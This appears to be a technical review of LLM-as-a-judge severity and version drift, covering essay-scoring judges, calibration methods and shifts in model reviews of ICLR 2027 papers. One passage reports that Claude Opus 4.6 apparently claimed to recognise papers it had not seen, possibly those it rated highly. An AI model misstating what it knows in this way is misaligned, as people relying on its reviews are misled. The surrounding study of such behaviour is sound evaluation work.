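The left side is the log-odds that judge $j$ gives essay $n$ a score of $k$ instead of the next score down, on criterion $d$ in run $r$. The essay's quality is $\theta_n$ and the judge's severity is $\alpha_j$. The other terms account for how hard it is to score well on the criterion ($\delta_d$), differences between repeat runs ($\rho_r$) and how hard it is to reach score $k$ from the one below ($\tau_k$). All the terms are in logits, and one extra logit of severity lowers an even chance of getting the higher of two neighbouring scores to 27%.

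The model is most useful when different judges score different systems. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that without an adjustment for severity, a system with a lenient judge can outrank a better system with a strict one. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits the model separately to human ratings and to LLM ratings, so each summary gets one quality estimate from each group.

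### Twelve judges and 2,377 essays

Sunkavalli tested 12 judges from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen through Amazon's Bedrock platform, after preregistering the hypotheses and analyses. The judges scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, which awards up to 200 points on each of five competencies. They also scored 1,400 English essays from ASAP, a 2012 competition on automated grading. Two trained people had already scored every ASAP essay. Each judge scored each essay at least three times, and the 110,571 calls cost about $460.

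On the Portuguese essays, Llama 3.3 70B scored 30 points higher than the human reference on average, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 189 points lower. The gap between them was 219 points on a 1,000-point scale, or 2.72 logits, which means that for the same essay, Llama's odds of giving the higher of two neighbouring scores were about 15 times Sonnet's. The other ten judges averaged 23 to 148 points below the reference.

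The human scores came from websites that correct practice essays, and the dataset doesn't identify the graders. A claim that Sonnet is 189 points too strict depends on how well those graders applied the official standard, but the 219-point gap between the judges does not.

People vary much less in severity than LLM judges, at least after training. The two human graders of each English essay set differed in average severity by 0.7% to 1.0% of the score range, while the judges' averages spanned 15% to 33%. Eleven judges would have a wider range than two people even if both groups varied equally, so Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations. The standard deviation for the judges was 8 to 15 times larger, though this ratio is rough because each human figure comes from a single pair of graders.

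The judges' order from lenient to strict was similar under a reworded Portuguese prompt (Kendall's tau of 0.89), but less so under a reworded English one (0.56).

### Why correlation can't detect severity

All 12 judges' scores had correlations of 0.47 to 0.56 with the human scores. These correlations don't show the 219-point gap, because adding a constant to every score leaves a correlation unchanged.

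Suppose people give three essays 400, 600 and 800 points. One judge gives them 430, 630 and 830, and another gives them 211, 411 and 611. Both judges' scores have a correlation of 1 with the human scores. But with a pass mark of 600, the first judge passes the same two essays as people do, and the second passes only one.

Quadratically weighted kappa, a common measure of agreement in essay grading, is more sensitive to severity. It penalises each disagreement by the square of its size, so it usually falls when a judge scores everything too low. But it doesn't show whether the judge is too strict or too lenient.

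### Five version changes

The table compares older and newer judges on the Portuguese essays. Severity is the average difference, in points, from the human reference, and a positive shift means the newer judge is more lenient.

| Change of judge | Severity | Shift | Correlation with people | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 → 4.5 | −101 → −56 | +45 | 0.51 → 0.51 | 0.32 → 0.36 |
| Sonnet 4.5 → 4.6 | −56 → −189 | −133 | 0.51 → 0.53 | 0.36 → 0.25 |
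| Opus 4.5 → 4.6 | −127 → −147 | −19 | 0.55 → 0.56 | 0.36 → 0.35 |
| Nova Lite → Nova 2 Lite | −148 → −23 | +125 | 0.47 → 0.50 | 0.18 → 0.33 |
| Llama 3.3 70B → Llama 4 Maverick | +30 → −40 | −71 | 0.50 → 0.53 | 0.38 → 0.38 |

All five shifts were larger than chance could explain, and Sonnet's two went in opposite directions. Bedrock could change what some of the model names pointed to, so each shift may combine a change in weights with a change in serving software.

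Sunkavalli predicted "silent drift", in which severity shifts but weighted kappa stays within 0.02 of its old value. None of the five pairs met that standard. Kappa clearly changed in four of them, and Sunkavalli considers the hypothesis refuted.

But the drift didn't show up in correlation with human ratings, the measure that many teams use. None of the correlations fell, and none rose by more than 0.03. Sonnet became 133 points stricter while its correlation rose slightly, so a team that tracked only correlation would have had no warning.

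"Refuted" is also too strong for the Llama pair. Its change in kappa had a 90% confidence interval from −0.013 to +0.030, which neither establishes a change nor rules one out. Kappa probably moved so little because the 71-point shift took Llama from 30 points above the human reference to 40 points below it, leaving it about as far off as before.

### A judge withdrawn during the study

Sunkavalli checked whether the judges changed during the study by having each one rescore the same 12 essays at temperature 0 at three points. Sonnet 4 failed the check between the Portuguese and English rounds because its provider had classed it as a legacy model and no longer accepted the study's requests. It has no English results, and the preregistered rules didn't allow a substitute.

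A refused request is easy to notice, so this wasn't a demanding test of the fixed essays. Sonnet 4 had already finished the Portuguese essays, so the shift from Sonnet 4 to 4.5 can still be measured on them.

### The other null results

Sunkavalli also tested whether correcting for severity changes which judges agree best with people. In the ranking by weighted kappa, the correction reversed the order of 16 pairs of judges, but the largest reversal was 0.029 and chance alone could produce reversals of up to 0.107. This is weak evidence that severity doesn't matter when choosing a judge, because the top five judges were within 0.031 of each other before the correction and the test couldn't have detected a reversal among them.

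Severity matters more if a team ranks judges by root-mean-square error, a measure of typical error that gives large mistakes extra weight. Sonnet 4.6 had the largest error of the 12 judges, at 243 points. The published figures imply that if each judge's average offset were removed, Sonnet 4.6 would have the smallest error, at about 153 points, and Llama 3.3 would fall from sixth place to last, at about 180. The other ten would be too close together to rank with confidence.

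Contrary to another prediction, judges were less accurate than a second trained person on three of the four English essay sets, where even the best judge had a larger error than the two human graders had with each other. Repeating the scoring didn't solve this, although each judge needed only one or two runs to give reproducible scores.

Sunkavalli measured halo as the correlation between a judge's separate scores for an essay after the Rasch model had accounted for quality and severity. In the planned comparison, judges scoring Portuguese essays showed more halo than people scoring English ones (0.26 against 0.15). But in a later check, where both scored the same traits of the same English essays, no judge showed more halo than the worse of the two human graders on either set.

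The human figures also depended heavily on the analysis. The same graders' halo was between 0.00 and 0.26 when Sunkavalli analysed them alone, and between 0.36 and 0.59 when he included the judges. He considers the comparison unresolved. Scoring each competency in a separate call looks more promising as a remedy for halo in judges. It cut the median halo from 0.31 to 0.16 across six cheap judges.

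### Calibration on 10 to 100 essays

The simplest correction for severity is to have people score a few essays, calculate the judge's average difference from their scores, and subtract that difference from all the judge's scores. Sunkavalli tried this after the preregistered analyses, using 200 random splits of the Portuguese data and testing each correction on 400 other essays.

| Correction | Human-scored essays | Typical error, in points |
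|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 191 |
| Average offset | 10 | 167 |
| Average offset | 30 | 162 |
| Average offset | 100 | 160 |
| Straight line | 100 | 154 |
| Percentile matching | 100 | 178 |

Ten essays were enough for most of the improvement, but a team that needs a reliable pass mark should use more. If the remaining differences between judge and human have a standard deviation of about 160 points, an offset estimated from ten essays has a standard error of about 50 points, compared with about 16 points for 100 essays.

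Even with 100 essays, most of the error remained. Some of it comes from inconsistent human scores, and much of the rest from judges disagreeing with people about particular essays, which no offset can correct. With a pass mark of 600, the uncorrected Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all essays and wrongly passed 1%. With the offset, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%, so it still got about a quarter of the decisions wrong. Sunkavalli concludes that none of the 12 judges should make pass-or-fail decisions unassisted.

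A small average error after calibration is weak evidence that a judge is accurate. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) calibrated judges against workers' ratings with isotonic regression, which fits a curve that never slopes downwards. The average bias fell to 0.003 or less, but the calibrated scores explained at most 8.5% of the variation in individual ratings. Giving every item the same average score, without using a judge, removed the bias about as well.

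A constant offset can also be the wrong correction, because a judge's error can vary with the quality of the essay. On the Portuguese essays, the judges scored the weakest fifth 62 points too high on average and the strongest fifth 216 points too low. Part of this pattern is a statistical artefact, because the essays with the lowest human scores include some that people underrated. To avoid this, Sunkavalli grouped the English essays by one grader's scores and compared the judges' scores with the other grader's. The judges still compressed the range of scores on two of the four sets, but they did not on the third, and they exaggerated the differences between essays on the fourth.

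### Equating two versions by hand

Linear equating allows for a different spread as well as a different average. If the same essays have mean $\mu_{\text{old}}$ and standard deviation $\sigma_{\text{old}}$ under the old judge, and $\mu_{\text{new}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{new}}$ under the new one, a new score $x$ becomes

$$y = \mu_{\text{old}} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{old}}}{\sigma_{\text{new}}}(x - \mu_{\text{new}})$$

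The 133-point fall in this example is the one from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, and the other values are invented. Suppose 100 essays average 540 under the old version, with a standard deviation of 120, and 407 under the new one, with a standard deviation of 100. A new score of 460 converts to 540 + 1.2 × (460 − 407), or about 604, which passes at the old mark of 600. Adding 133 points to the new score would give 593, which fails. The team could lower the pass mark to 457 instead of converting every score, since 540 + 1.2 × (457 − 407) = 600.

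Like equating, regression fits a straight line, but its line predicts the old scores as closely as possible. If the two versions' scores correlate at $r$, the regression slope is the equating slope multiplied by $r$. With a correlation of 0.8, regression converts the new score of 460 to about 591. Regression has a smaller typical error, but it pulls scores towards the average, which can change how many essays pass.

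This difference probably explains the last two rows of the calibration table. When a conversion gives the judge's scores the human mean and standard deviation $\sigma$, the typical error is $\sigma\sqrt{2(1-r)}$. With regression, it's $\sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}$. The human scores have a standard deviation of about 180 points and the average correlation is about 0.52, which gives errors of 177 and 154. The paper reports 178 for percentile matching, which gives the judge's scores the same distribution as the human scores, and 154 for what it calls linear equating, which therefore seems to be regression.

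These calculations suggest that percentile matching has the larger error mainly because it preserves the spread of the human scores, whereas Sunkavalli attributes the error to overfitting. A team that reports pass rates may still prefer percentile matching, despite its larger errors on individual essays. For Nova Lite, it wrongly passed 14% of essays and wrongly failed 14%, so the overall pass rate was right. The straight line wrongly passed 16% and wrongly failed 10%, which made the pass rate 6 points too high.

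Calibration also works for averages across a version change. A cohort rescored by Sonnet 4.6 instead of 4.5 would seem to have declined by 133 points. Calibrating each version on 100 human-scored essays reduced this apparent decline to 0.1 points on average, and to within 13 points in 95% of simulated cases. The averages can be right even if the versions rank individual essays differently. Zhang and Yang showed that no increasing conversion can undo such a change in ranking.

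### A check on 20 essays

A team needs fewer essays to detect a shift in severity than to correct one. Sunkavalli simulated a check in which the old and new versions of a judge each score the same 20 essays three times, and a paired t-test compares the averages. The check needs no human scores. For four of the five version changes, it detected the shift in at least 86% of simulations, and it gave false alarms in 4% to 6% of cases where the version hadn't changed.

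The check works because pairing removes differences in quality between essays. The standard deviation of the change per essay was between 47 and 104 points, depending on the pair of versions. Even at 47, the average over 20 essays has a standard error of about 10.5 points, so the 19-point Opus shift is less than two standard errors. Detecting that shift reliably took about 100 essays.

Tracking weighted kappa on 20 essays detected Sonnet's 133-point fall in only 77% of simulations, and it requires human scores. A team that repeats the paired test every week will also accumulate false alarms. Li's method and other continuous monitoring methods control these.

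### Models with more than one number per judge

The Rasch model describes a judge by its severity alone. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, use a more flexible one, the graded response model. The probability that text $j$ gets a score of at least $k$ under version $p$ of the judge's prompt is

$$P(Y_{pj} \ge k) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-\alpha_p(\theta_j-\beta_{pk}))}$$

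Here $\theta_j$ is the text's quality, which is the same under every prompt. Each prompt has its own thresholds $\beta_{pk}$ for how good a text must be to reach each score, and its own $\alpha_p$ for how sharply the scores respond to quality. This $\alpha_p$ isn't the severity $\alpha_j$ of the Rasch model. Choi and colleagues vary the prompt by adding typing errors, line breaks or synonyms. If a team treated two judge versions like two prompts, higher thresholds would indicate a stricter version, and a lower $\alpha_p$ would indicate a version that distinguishes less well between texts.

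The "quality" in this model is whatever the judge's scores have in common across prompts. If a judge gives longer answers higher scores under every prompt, the model's quality estimates will be higher for longer answers too.

Choi and colleagues also calculate reliability, which is the variance of the quality estimates divided by the sum of that variance and the estimates' average uncertainty. They treat a reliability below 0.7 as a sign that a model can't serve as a judge. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, objects that reliability depends on the texts as well as the judge. If the variance is 0.7 and the uncertainty is 0.3, reliability is 0.70. With more similar texts, the variance might be 0.3, and the same uncertainty would give a reliability of 0.50.

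Zhu demonstrates the problem with an older reliability statistic, KR-20. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked 180 short answers against lists of ten points and got 4.7% of its verdicts wrong. KR-20 was 0.522 for its verdicts and would have been 0.523 if all of them had been correct, so even a perfect judge would have looked unreliable.

### Fixed anchors

When examiners add questions to a test, they can estimate the properties of the new questions while keeping their estimates for the old ones fixed. This is called fixed-parameter calibration. In *Growing Pains*, Habba, Itzhak and colleagues apply it to benchmarks that grow over time, because re-estimating everything would take more work with each addition and would change old results. With 100 fixed questions per dataset, they predicted models' full scores to within 2 to 3 percentage points.

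Habba and colleagues studied models that answer questions, not models that judge. To use the method for judges, a team could fix the estimated quality of a set of saved answers, have the new judge score them and estimate only that judge's severity and thresholds. This would put the new judge on the old scale without changing past results. The quality of the saved answers must already be well estimated. On one of their two benchmark suites, Habba and colleagues needed about 100 reference models for reliable estimates, and most teams have far fewer judges than that.

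A related method is already in use at Meta. *GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026) presents a benchmark of 820 problems with a fixed leniency adjustment for each of five judges. The judges' raw scores differ by up to 8.2 percentage points. After adjustment, estimates of a model's ability from any one judge differ from the five-judge estimate by about 0.13 logits on average. That is still more than the margin of about 0.05 logits that the leaderboard reports for most models. A single adjustment per judge also can't correct a judge's bias towards models from its own family.

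### Lines and curves

*Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (Morandi, 2026) compares a straight-line correction of judge scores with a flexible curve. The line is $\hat y = \alpha + \beta j$, where $j$ is the judge's score and $\hat y$ is the corrected score. With 100 anchors, $\alpha$ was 1.10 and $\beta$ was 0.86, so a score of 3 became 3.68. The curve comes from a neural ODE, a small network that moves each score gradually to its corrected value.

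| Correction | Average error with 100 anchors | Average error with 1,500 anchors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.738 | 0.738 |
| Straight line | 0.356 | 0.359 |
| Curve | 0.340 | 0.320 |

The line stopped improving because a straight line can't follow a bend, however many anchors there are. Morandi still recommends the line for small samples, partly because it reproduced the overall distribution of scores better than the curve did with 100 anchors. That comparison used one random draw, in which the mismatch was 0.031 for the line and 0.058 for the curve. Over 50 draws, the line's mismatch averaged 0.060, and Morandi didn't repeat the test for the curve.

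Morandi treated GPT-4's ratings as the true scores and created the "judge" by distorting them with a formula, so the experiment involved no real judge and no human scores. The formula included a bend that no straight line could correct. The curve's better result with 1,500 anchors shows that it can learn such a bend, but not that real judges' scores contain one. The curve also can't reorder items, because two paths of a one-dimensional differential equation never cross.

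Morandi suggests investigating the judge if the slope of the line, $\beta$, may be below about 0.3, since the judge's scores then contain little information and the correction mostly returns the average. When Li calibrated a cheap judge against a stronger one, the slope was close to 0 for verbosity. It was close to 1 for helpfulness, where the correction reduced the error by 19%.

### What each method holds fixed

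| Method | What has to stay the same |
|---|---|
| Offset or linear equating | The relation between the two sets of scores, from the anchors to later items |
| Many-facet Rasch model | Each judge's severity, across all items |
| Graded response model | Each text's quality, across prompts or judge versions |
| Fixed-parameter calibration | The stored properties of the anchors |
| Morandi's line and curve | The judge, the human standard and the mix of items |

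These conditions can fail even when the judge's weights don't change. In an exploratory analysis, Sunkavalli had 11 judges give the same Portuguese essays one overall score instead of five separate ones. Severity shifted by −0.79 to +0.41 human standard deviations, depending on the judge, which is as large as some of the version shifts. A team that changes its rubric therefore needs to score its anchors again, even if it keeps the same judge.

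## Version drift in LLM reviews of conference papers

Newer releases can also be much stricter or more lenient when reviewing research papers. Guo measured this in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, an audit of 20 models released between February and November 2026. From 8 to 15 November, the models reviewed submissions to the ICLR 2027 conference, after the first human reviews were public but before any decisions.

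### How the audit worked

The main sample has 24 submissions, eight each with low, middling and high human ratings. Each model received a paper's main text without author names and could not search the web. It filled in ICLR's review form, which includes a rating of 1 (clear rejection), 2 (weak rejection), 3 (weak acceptance) or 4 (clear acceptance). Each model was told that most submissions are not accepted and asked for scores that were neither inflated nor deflated. It then estimated the paper's percentile among all submissions.

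The main measure is the accept share, the percentage of papers that a model rates 3 or 4. To keep memory out of the results, Guo prompted each model in separate sessions for information about each title. He excluded papers if the model's answers showed recall of the paper or of its acceptance, awards or popularity. He also excluded any review that mentioned recognising the paper. This left 22 to 24 papers per model.

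### From 82% to 12%

| Models, in order of release | Accept share on the main sample |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, 4.7, 4.8, 5, 5.5 | 82%, 46%, 54%, 17%, 12% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemini 4 Argon, Carbon, Hydrogen | 79%, 33%, 8%, 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6.1 Sol | 17%, 29%, 4% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-6.1 Terra | 8%, 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-6 Luna | 0%, 0% |

Human reviewers gave these papers a 3 or 4 in 31% of their reviews, so Opus went from much more lenient than people to stricter. Noise can't explain the change, because when Guo reran the first and last models in the Opus and Gemini rows, between one and five papers per model moved from 2 or below to 3 or above, or the reverse.

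He then tested the same two pairs on randomly drawn submissions. He had registered in advance that a drop of at least 25 points would count as drift. On 183 papers, the accept share fell 52 points, from 62% with Opus 4.6 to 10% with Opus 5.5. On 60 papers, it fell 53 points, from 68% with Gemini 3.8 Flash to 15% with Gemini 4 Hydrogen. No paper moved up in either comparison.

These drops are larger than a typical update would cause. The Opus pair spans four replacements in seven months, and the Gemini pair may partly reflect a switch between products, since Flash is a small model. Six of the 11 steps between consecutive generations on the main sample lowered the accept share by 25 to 71 points, and the other five changed it by 12 points or less.

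Most of the small changes in accept share were in OpenAI's models, but a judge can change even when its accept share is stable. Luna's share couldn't fall below 0%, and the two Luna versions' percentiles for the same papers had a correlation of only 0.10. For Terra, the correlation was 0.40. Some of this disagreement may be noise, but Guo doesn't report repeat-run correlations for these models, so the amount is unknown.

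### Swapping the critiques

A new version might be stricter because it finds more faults or because it penalises the same faults more heavily. Guo separated these explanations in three steps:

1. Both versions review the same papers.
2. He removes every score and every sentence about acceptance or rejection, leaving only the critique.
3. In a fresh session, each version rates both critiques on the 1 to 4 scale without seeing the paper.

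The table shows the resulting accept shares for the Gemini pair on the 24 main-sample papers.

| Author of the critique | Scored by 3.8 Flash | Scored by 4 Hydrogen | Author's original review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 56% | 54% | 79% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 2% | 6% | 8% |

The critique term is the effect of replacing the old critique with the new one. This replacement lowers the accept share by 54 points when Flash is the scorer and by 48 when Hydrogen is, so the term averages −51 points.

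The scorer term is the effect of changing the scorer while keeping the critique the same. The share falls by 2 points on Flash's critiques and rises by 4 on Hydrogen's, an average rise of 1 point.

Each version's original reviews were more lenient than its ratings of its own critiques, by 23 points for Flash (79 − 56) and 2 points for Hydrogen (8 − 6). The verdict term is the difference between these two gaps, 2 − 23 = −21 points.

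The three terms add up to the whole fall from 79% to 8% (−51 + 1 − 21 = −71). They always add up, because the critique and scorer terms together equal the change in how the versions rate their own critiques (here 6 − 56 = −50), and the verdict term is whatever remains. The sum therefore doesn't test whether the explanation is right. The individual terms still show that most of the Gemini drift came from the critiques, and that the two versions scored the same critique almost identically.

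The verdict term is harder to interpret. A model has the paper when it writes its original review, so it may be more lenient because of strengths its critique doesn't mention. Guo therefore repeated the Opus test and showed the scorer the paper along with the critique.

| Opus 4.6 → 5.5, 22 papers | Critique | Scorer | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scorer sees only the critique | −47 | +17 | −39 |
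| Scorer also sees the paper | −36 | −14 | −18 |

Giving the scorer the paper reduced the verdict term by more than half, so much of that term reflected missing information. It also reversed the scorer term, because Opus 5.5 was more lenient than Opus 4.6 when it saw only a critique but stricter when it could also read the paper. A team that tests a new judge only on written rationales could therefore get the direction of the shift wrong.

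The split between critique and scorer is also partly a matter of convention, because it depends on which is swapped first. With the paper visible, Opus 4.6 accepted 64% of papers when given its own critiques, and Opus 5.5 accepted 36% when given those same critiques. Both accepted 14% when given Opus 5.5's critiques. Swapping the critique first attributes the whole 50-point fall to the critique, while swapping the scorer first attributes 28 points to the scorer and 22 to the critique. The published terms average the two orders.

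The critique effect doesn't depend on Claude models doing the scoring. On 79 papers, GPT-6.1 Sol accepted 35% to 38% of Opus 4.6's critiques and 1% of Opus 5.5's. The effect was still 24 points after another model rewrote the critiques in neutral language, so harsher wording explains only part of it.

The rewritten critiques listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper for Opus 5.5 and 12 for Opus 4.6. GPT-6.1 Sol checked them on 30 papers and found that the text supported 83% of the weaknesses from Opus 5.5 and 87% of those from Opus 4.6. Opus 5.5 therefore seems to find about twice as many real faults, although the check didn't measure how serious they were.

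For a pair of GPT models, the critique term was only −4 without the paper but −21 with it. Without the paper, both versions accepted so few critiques that they could not differ by much.

### Thresholds and rankings

On 57 further papers, Opus 5.5's accept share was 44 points lower than Opus 4.6's, but the two versions' percentiles correlated at 0.73. Similarly, the severity of Sunkavalli's essay judges shifted a lot, but their correlation with human scores changed little.

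The ranking changed somewhat between versions. Repeat runs on the main sample correlated at 0.94 for Opus 4.6 and 0.87 for Opus 5.5. If the noise was similar on the 57 papers, the correlation between versions would be about 0.81 after correcting for it. In Zhang and Yang's terms, the order changed as well as the origin.

Setting the cutoff at a percentile, such as the 60th, instead of a rating would not avoid the problem either, because the percentile is only the model's own estimate. The median estimate on the main sample was 75 for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 56.5 for Gemini 4 Hydrogen.

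Selecting a fixed share of papers from each version's own ranking works better. When Guo took the top 30% from each Opus version, about 12 of the 17 selected papers were the same, compared with about 5 expected by chance. For Gemini, 13 of 18 were the same. This made the versions agree more with each other but did not clearly improve their agreement with human ratings.

Two other studies also found that score levels and rankings can change independently. Qin, Jie and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting LLM Scores in Peer Review*, had DeepSeek-V3.2 review 7,083 older ICLR submissions. By default, its scores averaged 1.46 points above human scores. Telling it to be as selective as an area chair, who oversees a group of papers, reduced that gap to 0.20 points but barely changed its rank correlation with human scores, which went from 0.377 to 0.387.

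In *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026), GPT-4o mini's kappa was 0.046 with a fixed cutoff of 6 and 0.288 with a cutoff chosen to match the real rejection rate. Averaging several runs didn't help when the cutoff was fixed.

### Which uses survive a version change

A fixed pass mark doesn't work across model versions. A rule that flags every paper rated below 3 would have flagged 4 of 22 main-sample papers with Opus 4.6 and 21 of 24 with Opus 5.5. Stating the acceptance rate in the prompt widened the gap between the two versions. When Guo told the models to give a 3 or 4 to roughly the top 30% of submissions, Opus 4.6 accepted 92% and Opus 5.5 accepted 12%.

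*Local AI pre-screening for human triple-blind peer review in health sciences* (2026) proposes requiring an average score of at least 3.5 out of 5 from three LLMs before people review a manuscript. The proposed threshold is provisional and would be recalibrated after a pilot. It would also need recalibrating each time one of the models changes.

Version drift affects the ranking of a batch of papers less, provided that one version scores the whole batch. These rankings contain some useful information. On 99 papers, Opus 5.5's percentiles correlated at 0.44 with the average rating of two human reviewers, compared with 0.23 for a third human. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.01 to 0.42. The human benchmark is also low. Across all 36,464 ICLR 2027 submissions with three reviews, one reviewer's rating correlates at just 0.20 with the average of the other two.

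A model's ratings can hide differences between papers that its percentiles show. GPT-6.1 Sol rated 23 of the 24 main-sample papers a 2, much as Mistral 3.2's ratings collapsed to a single score. On ICLR 2026 papers with known decisions, GPT-6.1 Sol's percentiles partly separated accepted papers from rejected ones, but its ratings did not.

People can also use judges to find possible faults, which they then weigh themselves. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how the AAAI-26 conference gave 22,977 papers an AI review with no score or recommendation, so there was no pass mark to drift. The content of such reviews can still change with the model version. Opus 4.6 raised concerns about novelty in 18% of its reviews, while Claude models from Opus 4.7 onwards did so in 46% to 83%.

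### Memory of decided papers

Many tests of LLM reviewers use papers with public decisions, so that testers can compare the model's verdicts with the real ones. But the model may have learned those decisions in training. ICLR, for example, keeps even rejected and withdrawn submissions public. A newer version with more recent training data could therefore look like a better judge only because it has memorized more of the decisions.

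Some models clearly remember the papers. Given only the titles of 60 decided ICLR 2026 submissions, Opus 5.5 recognised 28 and named a first author for 27, all correctly. It recognised none of 20 invented titles and only 2 of 30 ICLR 2027 submissions. Opus 4.6 recognised 1 of the 60.

A model can sometimes name a paper's author without remembering the paper. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (Gloire and Mitra, 2026) found that models given five candidates could often narrow down who had likely written a paper published after their training. Opus 5.5 had no list of candidates, so memory is a much more likely explanation for its answers.

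A model can remember a paper without remembering its decision, and there is little evidence that memory changed the verdicts. Opus 5.5 wrote in its reviews that it recognised 14 decided papers. It accepted 5 of them, as many as its acceptance rates on similar unrecognised papers predict. *PaperScorer* (Konan, Liu and Liu, 2026) found that GPT-5.5 claimed to remember many ICLR decisions but recalled them no better than chance. GPT-5.5 was also no more accurate on the papers it recognised than on the others.

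Opus 4.6 accepted all 11 decided papers that it said it recognised, when about 5 acceptances would be expected. Memory explains this poorly, although Guo reports it alongside the evidence on memory. Four of the 11 had been rejected or withdrawn, and the model had recognised none of them in the earlier sessions. It also claimed to recognise 19 ICLR 2027 submissions that first appeared online three to nine months after its release. Opus 4.6 may tend to say that it recognises papers it rates highly.

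Excluding recognised papers can also distort a test. The earlier sessions flagged 24 of 40 decided papers as recognised by Opus 5.5, including all eight chosen for talks, so a test on the rest would include few of the strongest papers. The choice of papers also affects the measured drift. The gap between the two Opus versions was only 14 points on 21 decided papers that neither version said it recognised.

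### Limits and the pending comparison

The full comparison of 20 models uses at most 24 papers per model, and the critique swaps cover one pair of versions per company. All the submissions had a version on the preprint site arXiv. Only 29% of those Guo tried had one, and these papers tend to have higher ratings. LLMs may also have contributed to the human reviews. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) report in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* that 22.5% of surveyed reviewers at another conference, ICML 2026, reported using an LLM although their assigned policy prohibited it.

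The size of the gap may also depend on the review form and settings. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues, 2026) used a six-level form and low reasoning effort on 150 other ICLR 2027 submissions. Gemini 3.8 Flash rated 96% of them weak accept or higher, and Gemini 4 Argon rated 80% that way. This 16-point gap is much smaller than the 46-point gap between the same two models in Guo's main sample.

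The comparison with the real decisions must wait until ICLR announces them on 16 December 2026. Guo preregistered four analysis plans, covering up to 1,000 random submissions. The questions include whether a model's percentiles predict acceptance as well as a single human reviewer's score, and whether two versions rank the decided papers equally well. The measure is AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen accepted paper ranks above a randomly chosen rejected one, and the versions count as equal if their AUCs are within 0.05. With about 27% of papers accepted, an AUC of 0.7 would have a standard error of roughly 0.05 on the 183 Opus papers and 0.08 on the 60 Gemini papers, so the decisions may not be enough to tell whether the versions rank papers equally well.

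## Telling a changed judge from a changed system

Guo knew which two versions of a model he was comparing. A team that uses a judge through a provider's API may not know this, because the provider can change the judge while the team's code stays the same. The team then sees only that its average score has moved.

### How a hosted judge changes

Aliases are the most obvious risk, since a provider can point them to a different model at any time. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists four snapshots released under the name chat-latest between May and August 2026. The second came out on the same day as an update to GPT-5.5 Instant that, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, made replies easier to read, with fewer bullet points. The notes don't mention any effect on the model's verdicts as a judge.

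Requesting an exact version is safer, but it doesn't always prevent a change. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026, and by 8 October, eight weeks later, it was redirecting requests for that model to Gemini 3.8 Flash. In March, Google began redirecting requests for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which Artificial Analysis had used as a judge, to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 11 days after announcing that it would shut the older model down. Users notice when a provider refuses requests, as happened to Sunkavalli in the middle of his study, but they can miss a redirect because it still returns a normal-looking score.

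Anthropic's policy, set out in *Model IDs and versioning*, is never to change the weights behind a model ID, although aliases for some older models move to the newest dated version. The policy doesn't cover the serving software, such as the request router, the safety classifiers and the code that picks each word. Anthropic warns that updates to this software occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour. OpenAI also changes its serving software while keeping the same model names. In February 2026 it made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster without changing the weights, and in March it fixed a fault in how GPT-5.4 processes images, a change that could affect a judge that scores images.

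Serving faults can go undiagnosed for weeks. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a fault that began on 5 August 2025 and sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers. It affected 0.8% of requests at first and, after a routine change to load balancing, 16% in the worst hour. A user whose request went to a wrong server was likely to be sent there again, so the fault could have badly affected one team's judge while another's worked normally. Anthropic's evaluations missed the problem, partly because they were noisy and partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. An earlier fault, from December 2024, sometimes dropped the most probable word at temperature 0.

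Withdrawal is easier to plan for, but the notice can be short. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, unless safety or compliance requires a faster timeline, but says it may withdraw preview models with about two weeks' notice. It gave only three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which will shut down on 14 January 2027.

### Testing the model behind an API

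Researchers have measured such changes from the outside for several years. In *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared versions of ChatGPT on benchmarks. They had earlier found significant shifts in a third of the machine-learning APIs they tested, none of which served language models. But running whole benchmarks is expensive. One project that ran them daily on five LLM APIs stopped after 40 days because of the cost.

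A cheaper test uses log probabilities, which some APIs return to show how probable the model considered each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x" repeatedly in two periods and compare the first token of the replies. If $\bar a_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar a_i^{(2)}$ are token $i$'s average log probabilities in the two periods, and there are $n$ tokens, the difference is

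$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)} - \bar a_i^{(2)}\right|$$

The test then shuffles the replies between the periods many times. If shuffling rarely produces a difference as large as $S$, the endpoint (one model as served by one provider) has probably changed. At GPT-4.1's prices, testing an endpoint every hour would cost $0.14 a year. The study monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers for more than four months. At six of those providers, endpoints changed between 0.8 and 2.2 times a year on average.

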